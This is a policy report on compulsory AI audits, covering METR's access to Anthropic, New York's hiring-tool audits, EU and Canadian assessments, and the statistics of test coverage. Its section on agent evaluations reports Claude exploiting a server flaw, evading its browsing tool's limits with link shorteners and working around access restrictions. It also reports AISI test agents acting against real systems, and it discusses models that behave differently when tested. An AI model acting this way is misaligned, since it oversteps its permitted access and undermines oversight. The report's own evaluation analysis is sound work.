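- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat visits. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

To measure honesty under the old system, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of the comparison factories without telling the auditors. At these factories, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely put a factory within the legal limit, many of them just below it. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely, a rate of about 6%.

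Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully for the factories in the new one. So the improvement came at least partly from changing auditors' incentives, not simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was lower by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely factories differ from one another). The most polluting factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations and would now learn about them.

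Duflo and colleagues tested all four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat visits, for instance, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. They also found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus improved reporting further.

### What carries over to AI

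The experiment gives strong reason to doubt that licensing and rotation are enough, because auditors in Gujarat had both and still misreported. An AI law that licenses evaluators but lets developers choose and pay them would repeat much of Gujarat's old system. The Illinois audit has even fewer safeguards, since the state doesn't license the auditors. A regulator could also watch for fees too low to cover the necessary tests, which are a warning sign in any industry.

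A regulator could assign auditors by lot, pay them from a levy on vendors, and have a second team repeat a fifth of the tests on the same version of the system. Together, these measures would probably suit hiring tools best, because many companies sell them and an auditor can easily test one for sex discrimination using pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex.

Assigning evaluators by lottery is harder for frontier models. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, all doing much the same work. Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and some specialise in one danger, so a lottery might give a cybersecurity team a question about biological viruses. The authority could draw lots among the organisations qualified for each type of risk, but there might be only one or two for each.

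The accuracy bonus is also hard to copy. Two laboratories that measure the same pollutant by the same method can expect similar results, but no comparable standard exists for judging how likely a model is to escape its developer's control. A bonus for matching the second evaluator might therefore reward caution or conformity rather than accuracy. It would be safer to pay the bonus only for tests that others can repeat exactly, and to have reviewers judge the rest.

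The factories cut pollution because they expected penalties. More honest evaluations of AI models would still inform the public, but developers would have less reason to act on them in places where a bad result has no legal consequence.

### What evaluators can learn at each level of access

An honest and competent evaluator can still miss a fault if the developer restricts its access. Wider access lets the evaluator find more, but it also exposes more to theft.

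#### Queries only

At this level, the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs, much as a customer would. This is enough to find out whether a ranking tool scores women lower on identical CVs, or whether a chatbot gives the public instructions for a cyberattack. But the evaluator can't tell why a model refuses to plan an attack. The model may lack the ability, or a filter may have blocked an answer it could have given.

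This level adds little security risk because the evaluator sees roughly what any customer can, but attackers can still steal the evaluator's login details. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026 and used up a substantial amount of its credit.

#### Queries with safeguards removed

The developer can switch off its filters or give evaluators a version of the model that was not trained to refuse. Suppose the public version refuses 98 of 100 questions about planning a cyberattack, and the unrestricted version answers 80 of them correctly. The model is dangerous, and only the safeguards protect the public. An evaluator who can query only the public version might conclude that the model knows very little.

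Developers can also show evaluators the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the unedited chains of thought. This text can reveal a plan to deceive the user even when the answer looks harmless, but it may not be a complete record of how the model reached the answer.

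Anyone who stole the evaluator's key could use an unrestricted model. The developer can reduce this risk by making the key expire quickly or accepting queries only from approved computers.

#### Internal states and weights

Internal states are the numbers a model computes while processing an input. An evaluator with access to them can look for a pattern that appears when the model recognises a test, suppress it, and check whether the model behaves worse. An evaluator with access to the weights can also train the model briefly on a dangerous task. If performance jumps after a few examples, the model may already have had the ability without showing it. Inspecting a ranking tool might show that it penalises career breaks, which could explain why it ranks mothers lower.

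These methods are still imprecise, because a pattern that seems to mark a test may mean something else. Access to the weights also carries the most serious security risk, since anyone who copies them can run the model indefinitely without safeguards, and the developer can't recall it. Evaluators should therefore normally work with the weights on the developer's secured computers, so that no copy leaves the building.

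#### Documents and staff

Records and interviews can reveal faults in a developer's conduct that no test of the model would show. The developer may have left out a test result, ignored an engineer's warning, or drawn a confident conclusion from weak evidence.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the section on automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited an internal survey about its staff's use of the model, but METR thought it was weak evidence of the overall risk because of its sample size, question framing, and other flaws. As METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes, much of the evidence behind Anthropic's report was not public, so an ordinary reader could not have made the same check.

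The developer still decides which documents exist and can coach its staff. METR has acknowledged that the methods it used in an earlier review of this kind would not have stopped a developer determined to game the review.

Documents may also contain training methods that competitors want to copy, which makes an evaluator's computers a target. In May 2026, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection left open by mistake. They failed, and METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. It still called this attack and the earlier theft near-misses, and spent more on security.

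A company can grant extensive access to documents and staff without letting the evaluator query the model, as Anthropic did in the autumn of 2026.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR examined whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speedup came from AI doing the research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

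Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from several stages of training, the computation used in each, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

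METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but was very unsure of this share.

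The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the result fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later growth. On the public evidence alone, a reader could reasonably accept that progress had accelerated but doubt that it had doubled.

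#### What Anthropic redacted

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed evidence included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of forecasts and of bottlenecks that might slow development. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

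That is a legitimate reason, since publishing better training methods could speed up the development that worries METR. Withholding them also protects Anthropic from its competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much of the missing material would have helped those competitors. METR's agreement partly makes up for this by letting METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR also published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. A statute could give every evaluator the same disclosure right.

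The access nevertheless let METR find something the public could not have found alone, that Anthropic's public report understated overall how much AI was speeding up its research. In that report, published in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up the research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

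In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. This disagreement matters more than the difference between 1.97 and 2, because developers use such thresholds to decide when they need to take further precautions.

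The assessment also shows the limits of voluntary access. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic ended the check before METR had reached a conclusion. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It is therefore hard to know whether an evaluator in METR's position would criticise a company as freely as one with a legal right to continued access.

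In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, but kept the right to require redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Outsiders can't fully repeat METR's assessment while most of the key evidence is secret.

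A government could see that evidence without publishing it. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the information. A law could instead require the evaluator to routinely send its unredacted report to a public authority, and penalize officials who leak it. This would address Anthropic's stated concern about competitors much better than giving everyone the same redacted copy, provided the authority can keep the report secure.

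### Shortages of staff and money

California and dozens of countries want compulsory AI audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). METR's work at Anthropic took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 27 weeks of work for one person, to cover one subject at one company. At that rate, a rough estimate is that examining four types of risk at five developers three times a year would take about 35 full-time specialists.

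That is not a large number, but developers want to hire the same people. Anthropic offered a job to one member of METR's team, who declined it. METR disclosed the offer and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Barring evaluators from joining a developer for a year or two after an assessment would reduce the conflict, but could make evaluation a less attractive career.

Funding is a problem for both private and public evaluators. An organisation that refuses fees from developers depends on donors, whose support may not grow with the number of assessments a law requires. CAISSI, the federal testing centre, has only a small budget for all its work. A levy on developers, paid into a central fund like the one in Gujarat, could pay for more staff without letting any developer choose who receives the money.

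METR's staff have nevertheless said that companies' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than limits on METR's own capacity or expertise. They thought this was especially true of less laborious work, such as reviewing a company's safety policy or placing an observer inside the company. More money would help most with full evaluations, which take far more labour, but it would not give an evaluator access that a developer had refused.

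## What happened where assessments were already compulsory?

A law that requires companies to hire evaluators also needs an authority that notices when they don't. New York City has struggled to detect violations since July 2023, when it began enforcing Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. The EU's very large online platforms and Canada's federal departments have also had to assess their systems for several years. These assessments have produced many documents, but there is little evidence that the documents led anyone to change or withdraw a system.

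### New York City's bias audit

Under New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, an employer may use an automated tool to screen applicants only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

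The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, the auditor finds the selection rate, which is the share of applicants who advance. Dividing that by the selection rate of the most successful group gives the impact ratio. Suppose a supermarket chain uses a ranking tool on 400 applicants whose sex it knows, and on 40 others who did not state theirs:

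| Group | Applied | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 100 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Women | 200 | 82 | 41% | 0.82 |
| Women, if the 40 others were all women and none advanced | 240 | 82 | 34% | 0.68 |

Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The chain's published ratio of 0.82 would look acceptable, although the true figure could be as low as 0.68. The city requires the auditor to report how many people are missing from the calculation, but not to estimate how they might change the ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found that many of the tools with acceptable published ratios could violate the rule once missing data is accounted for.

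Some tools score applicants rather than select them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median score of all applicants. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, the ratio is a perfect 1.00, even if the 20 highest scores all belong to men. In that case, an employer that interviews only the top 20 would meet no women.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without violating this law, though doing so might violate other laws on discrimination. The audit also doesn't cover disability or age, so a tool that ranked every disabled applicant last could still get perfect ratios.

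### Why so few audits appeared

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for audits, as a job applicant might. They searched in October and November 2023 and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers had drawn the employers at random from a list of mostly firms that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for warehouses or restaurants. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

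The study found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

These figures don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law, because some may not have used automated tools and others may have used tools the law doesn't cover. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

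Two supermarket chains could therefore use identical software and have different duties. A chain that gives the tool's score a weight of 50%, work experience 30% and a questionnaire 20% needs an audit, but one that gives the score 45% and a recruiter's opinion 55% does not. Applicants can't see these weights, and each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. The study calls the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law.

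Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. That employer changed its behaviour to avoid the audit rather than in response to a bad result.

Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant sue, or draw attention from the federal agency that enforces discrimination law. By the study's calculation, the maximum fine for ignoring Local Law 144 is $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more. A company's lawyers might therefore reasonably prefer to risk the fine.

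The published results are consistent with this. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Yet in interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate that rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and did not publish it. These impressions are weaker evidence than a random sample of tools, but they make it risky to treat the published ratios as typical. Employers also omitted a fifth of the ratios, most of them for indigenous people, because the city's rules allow them to leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

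The omissions have a statistical justification, because ratios for small groups are unstable. In the city's worked example, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, giving a ratio of 0.79, and one more selection would raise it to 0.90. But if an auditor leaves the group out, nobody checks how the tool treats it. The auditor could instead combine several years of data to get a more stable ratio.

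By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 reports. The audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, but much of that software may fall outside the law, so the difference doesn't measure evasion.

The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public register. Some employers also posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the old results. Without those results, researchers can't easily tell whether the tools became fairer after the law took effect.

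### The state's review of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and received only two about hiring tools in that period, according to Hoodline (2026).

The comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's information line. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, whose consultancy sells bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Better call handling would probably bring in more complaints, but applicants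 who don't know how an employer used a tool would still have little basis for one.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one violation. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results. The 17 are unproven, but the size of the difference suggests that the department read the audits superficially.

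More seriously, neither review could include an employer that used a covered tool and published nothing, which is probably the worst violation. The 32 companies came from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, and every company on those lists had published something.

It is also unclear how much power the department had to look for such employers. *Null Compliance* says the law does not let the department investigate proactively, but the comptroller concluded that the department could do so and rarely did. The text of the law lets the city's lawyers go to court over a violation but does not mention inspections.

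In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), Mayuga told the city council that the department she then led was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. A lack of resources can't be the whole explanation, though. According to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), the city's technology office had agreed to help assess tools, but the department often didn't ask.

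The department fully accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted one. It promised to track complaints properly, consult the technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that did not rely on complaints, and it did not commit to fully investigating the 17 potential violations.

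The department has since become more active. Its current commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that it now has more money, more staff and a research division. Algorithmic decision-making is among its early priorities. The new staff could make a large difference if they reread the existing audits and also look for employers that have published none.

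Connecticut's new law on hiring tools, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's Local Law 144 but requires notices instead of bias audits. Employers there still have a reason to test their tools, because courts may consider bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. New York's publication rule, by contrast, gives employers a reason to withhold their results.

### Audits of large online platforms in the EU

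Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission designates the very large platforms and search engines by name, so it is clear which services are covered. At least once a year, each must assess the risks that its service poses to society, including risks from its recommendation algorithms, and hire an independent auditor to check whether it complies with the act. The platforms publish both the risk assessment and the audit report, so a missing report is easy to notice.

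According to Compact (2026), 19 services had audits in 2024, and every report except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions. In 2025 the number of services rose to 23, and 19 received negative opinions. Temu and XNXX had not published reports when the others did.

The auditors' verdicts on individual duties look much better than their overall opinions. KPMG (2026) found that the share of positive verdicts rose from 72% in the first round to 79% in the second, while negative verdicts fell from 11% to 6%. Both sets of figures can be right, because one failed duty is enough to make the overall opinion negative. The improvement may mean that platforms corrected faults or that auditors became more lenient.

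The case of the social network X gives some reason to suspect that auditors are lenient. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical than other platforms' auditors and found against X on duties that the Commission was already investigating. X then hired a different firm, BDO, instead of working toward FTI's recommendations, according to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). This may make other auditors more lenient, since they also depend on their clients for repeat business.

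Auditors can also end up applying the platform's own standards. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that some of the first audit reports disclosed compliance benchmarks that the platforms had defined. Disclosing a benchmark at least lets outsiders judge whether it is too easy.

The platforms' own risk assessments seem to have changed little between the two rounds. Liberties, a civil liberties organisation, compared what they wrote about threats to elections and public debate and found "no meaningful evolution". *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) describes how the Commission and national authorities spent a year searching the first round for the most common risks. That work can help regulators decide where to look, but it does not make any platform fix a specific fault.

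One platform did withdraw a feature over a missing risk assessment. In April 2024 TikTok launched a programme in France and Spain that rewarded users for watching videos. The Commission suspected that TikTok had not properly assessed the risk of addiction beforehand, opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the programme. TikTok withdrew it from the EU, and in August the Commission made the withdrawal binding. The duty to assess risks gave the Commission grounds to act quickly, before anyone had proved that the programme was addictive.

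The Commission issued its first fine under the act in December 2025, when it fined X 120 million euros. The audits played no comparable role in that case. The Commission had opened the investigation in December 2023, a year before the first audit reports appeared.

### Canada's published questionnaires

Canada has required federal departments to complete a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, since its directive took effect in April 2019. An early report, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, cited the Globe and Mail's finding that only one assessment had been submitted, by the Treasury Board, which is responsible for the directive.

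More departments have since taken part. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) reports that the employment and transport departments, Veterans Affairs and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police had all assessed systems by August 2024. Many systems still have no published assessment, but as in New York, this proves little, because the directive doesn't cover every system and each department publishes its own results.

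Research Money reports that an expert named McKelvey also criticized the assessment itself, saying that a questionnaire may be a weak way to evaluate a system and that the score leaves room for interpretation. The Treasury Board's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists the directive's scope, peer review and the timing of publication among the challenges to address. Timing matters because outsiders can't influence a system's design if they first read about it after launch.

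Published assessments also don't clearly show whether the process improves systems. A department must complete a new assessment to change a project's risk level, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Comparing the old and new versions could show that a department added human review, for example, but not whether the assessment prompted the change. An assessment that led a department to abandon a risky project at the design stage would have worked well, but the public might never hear of it. The lack of documented withdrawals is therefore weaker evidence of failure in Canada than it would be for systems already in use.

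### The staff an authority needs

An authority first needs staff to identify who the rules cover. This is easy for the AI Office, because few companies train models above the EU's computing threshold. It will be much harder for national authorities, because almost any large employer might use a high-risk hiring tool. National authorities will have to survey vendors, read job advertisements and ask employers how they use their software, or they will repeat New York's mistake of examining only the companies that come forward.

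An authority needs some staff to receive reports, keep a register, preserve old versions and chase missing submissions, but it needs many more to read the reports. Suppose it receives 1,000 assessments a year and a careful reading takes two days. At about 220 working days per person, reading them all takes nine full-time staff. If one assessment in ten needs ten further days of follow-up, to obtain missing data or repeat a test, the authority needs four or five more. These numbers are rough, but an authority with three people would clearly have to skip most of the work.

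Follow-up includes checking that a company has made the changes it promised. According to Timko and Schmidt, New York's few enforcement actions did not include this check. Sanctions require lawyers who can prove a violation and defend the decision on appeal. An authority that spends its whole budget on receiving and reading reports may be unable to punish the violations it finds.

About 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff are safety specialists, and most of them have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. At the end of July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. The safety unit has about a quarter of that,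 though other units may share the work.

Money alone won't fix the EU AI Office's shortage of specialists. Commission staff must be EU citizens, and there is political pressure to balance nationalities, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Few Europeans have the necessary expertise. Seconded national experts or contracts with outside evaluators could help, but the Office would still need enough of its own specialists to judge the outsiders' work.

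Reliable figures are harder to find for the member states, which had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. Their slow progress was one reason for the postponement of July 2026, so many were probably still not ready almost a year after the deadline. A ministry can also name an authority long before it hires anyone who can test a hiring tool.

There is also no firm public total for the notified bodies designated to assess AI systems. Few providers will need one before December 2027, but a shortage then would delay any biometric system that can't go on sale without a notified body's certificate. A hiring tool needs no such certificate, so a shortage of staff at the national authority wouldn't delay it. The tool would go on sale without anyone outside the company checking it.

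## Can required evaluations find dangerous or faulty outputs?

Even an authority with enough staff to read every report depends on the tests behind them. Evaluations are good at finding common faults if the tests resemble real use. Ruling out rare faults takes a very large number of tests, and testers who find no dangerous ability may have failed to bring it out.

### Faulty outputs and dangerous outputs

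A faulty output is wrong, biased or unreliable. For example, a chatbot gives a voter the wrong registration deadline, or a hiring tool scores a CV lower when it carries a woman's name. A dangerous output gives someone serious help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Dangerous outputs also include harmful actions that an AI agent takes on its own, such as breaking into another company's computers. Faulty outputs can also kill people, for example when a chatbot tells someone with a blood clot in the lung to wait until morning to seek care, but evaluators look for the two kinds of output in different ways.

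| Problem | Usual test | What the evaluator measures |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | Questions with known answers | Share of answers that are wrong |
| Bias | Pairs of inputs that differ only in sex, disability or another trait | Difference in results between the groups |
| Unreliable answers | The same question, many times | How often the answer changes |
| Help with weapons or cyberattacks | Expert tasks, with the model's safeguards on and off | What the model, or a person using it, can achieve |
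| Harmful action by an agent | Long tasks in a closed environment, plus records of real use | Whether the agent goes beyond what it was told to do |

Tests for faulty outputs mostly estimate how often they occur, so the evaluator needs a representative sample of ordinary use. Tests for dangerous outputs are more like a search. If a model produces a working cyberattack on the evaluator's 400th attempt, that proves the model can do it, but 400 failed attempts don't prove that it can't, because an attacker may have more patience or a better idea.

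An evaluation made up only of questions and answers would miss many of the actions that agents take. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own browsing tool. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. To find such behaviour, an evaluator has to give the model tools and a long task, then read the record of what it did.

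Realistic tests of this kind carry their own risks. During a test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents acted against real systems and people. They had internet access because the institute wanted to give them a real attacker's tools. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations in response. According to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it then tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they run and reassessed their design. By 1 October it could resume most of its evaluations. The tighter controls seem necessary, but an agent with less internet access imitates a real attacker less accurately.

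A test's sensitivity is the share of dangerous or faulty systems that it catches, and its false alarm rate is the share of acceptable systems that it wrongly flags. Evaluators can estimate both for a bias test by planting a known bias in a copy of the ranking tool and checking whether the test finds it. Sensitivity is much harder to estimate for frontier models, because evaluators rarely have a set of models known to be dangerous.

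### What a clean result proves

Suppose a company asks its chatbot 3,000 questions and gets no faulty answers. The chatbot could still fail once in every 1,000 uses. If people use it a million times a day, that rate would mean 1,000 failures a day.

This follows from a shortcut called the rule of three. If n independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the true failure rate is p, each test passes with probability 1 − p, and all n tests pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which this probability is 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

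| Independent tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures a day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far below the upper bound, or even zero. But a company that wants to show that its product fails less than once in 10,000 uses needs about 30,000 tests with no failures. A single failure in those tests would raise the bound by more than half, to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of tests.

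This matters more when more people use the system. If a supermarket chain ranks 2,000 applicants a year with a tool that passed 3,000 clean tests, the bound allows about two failures a year, which recruiters might well catch and correct. The same result is much less reassuring for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

The rule also works only if the tests are independent. A company that writes 30 questions and asks each one 100 times has run 3,000 tests, but if the chatbot answers each question the same way every time, the company has learned about only 30 questions. The bound for a new question is then closer to 3/30, or 1 in 10.

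More importantly, the tests must resemble real use. If the company draws its questions from well-written English emails, the bound doesn't cover users who make spelling mistakes or write in Spanish. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which small changes to the form of a harmful request, but not its meaning, made leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time. An evaluator who tried only one form could therefore get a badly misleading result.

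This assumption fails almost completely for deliberate misuse. A person who wants help with a weapon tries one version of a request after another until something works, rather than picking one at random. Even a failure rate of one in a million among ordinary requests would offer little protection if an attacker could find the failing request and share it. The rule of three is therefore useful for assessing faulty outputs in ordinary use, but it provides almost no evidence that a model cannot help an attacker.

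### Who decides what failure rate is acceptable?

A company can measure its system's failure rate perfectly and still not know whether it may sell the product. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no number. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) found no adopted standard, guideline or court ruling that explains what "appropriate" means. They expect a European standard on accuracy, now in preparation, to cover how providers choose, measure and document their results, but to leave the hard choices about acceptable errors to the providers.

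Their example is an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Suppose 2 in every 1,000 users have melanoma. An app that told everyone they were healthy would be right 99.8% of the time but miss every case, giving it a sensitivity of zero. A provider could catch more cases by making the app more cautious, but the app would then send more healthy people to a doctor. Deciding how many false alarms are worth one early diagnosis is a value judgment. A provider that reports only accuracy makes that judgment without disclosing it, because accuracy treats both errors as equally bad.

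The Act makes some of these choices visible. Providers must document the metrics they used, justify them for the particular system, and state its accuracy for the groups on which they intend to use it. An authority that reads this documentation can at least ask why the provider of the ranking tool measured overall accuracy and not the gap between men and women. It would find it harder to prove that a given gap is illegal under Article 15.

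Levy and Perl claim more broadly that no major regulatory framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. China's content standard is a partial exception because it sets pass marks, but the marks don't account for how many people would see the unacceptable answers.

#### The proposal for statistical certification

To fill this gap, Levy and Perl propose certifying systems in two stages. A public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions in which the system must stay within it. Engineers then test whether the system meets that requirement. The authority has to publish both choices in advance, so a provider can't adjust the limit after seeing its results.

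Levy and Perl take the idea from aviation, where the most critical functions may fail no more than once in a billion hours. Their example is a car's automatic emergency brake, which has to recognise pedestrians despite glare, a scratched lens or electronic noise. The test works roughly as follows:

1. The engineers draw a random set of images that the system classifies correctly.
2. They make many slightly altered versions of each image, for instance with added glare, and record how confident the system is in its most likely wrong answer.
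3. If these confidence scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), or can be converted into one, the engineers use the curve to calculate how often the wrong answer would win.
4. They average the results over all the images and add a margin for sampling error.

The system passes if the final figure is below the authority's limit. The engineers need the system's confidence scores but not its weights or code, so an outside body could repeat the test after every material update. On networks small enough for a computer to work out the exact answer, the method's estimate was within one percentage point of it.

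The method assumes a normal distribution, which often fails for language models, for example when the alterations are typing errors. The mathematical guarantee then no longer holds, though the estimates can still be close to the truth (in one comparison, 94.44% against a true 94.61%). Levy and Perl also acknowledge that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic fault, and that the certificate is no longer valid if real conditions differ from those tested. It doesn't cover fairness or deliberate attacks, so it could not show that the ranking tool treats women equally or that a chatbot is safe from misuse.

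The number in Levy and Perl's example would also need an impractically large sample. They calculate the margin for sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, which works for almost any kind of data but requires very large samples. For a margin of one in a billion with 99% confidence, it requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. A computer that processed a million images a second would need more than 70,000 years. Counting only passes and failures would reduce the requirement to about 4.6 billion tests without a failure, but the tests would have to use independent, realistic road scenes, and nobody is likely to have that many. Levy and Perl present the brake as a proof of concept and did not certify a real one.

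The proposal's first stage is more convincing than its second. An authority could set a public limit without using this particular method, and choose one that a test can verify. For the ranking tool, it might require evidence that changing the applicant's name alters the shortlist in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. A provider could meet this requirement by testing 3,000 varied pairs of CVs and finding no change in the shortlist. For rarer and more serious failures, the authority would have to rely on other safeguards, such as human review or limits on what the system may do.

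### What outsiders found by asking chatbots about voting

Common faults are much easier to find. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had researchers question seven AI products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's most common search suggestions and collected more than 150,000 answers about 63 close races. Gardner (2026) published the interim results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*.

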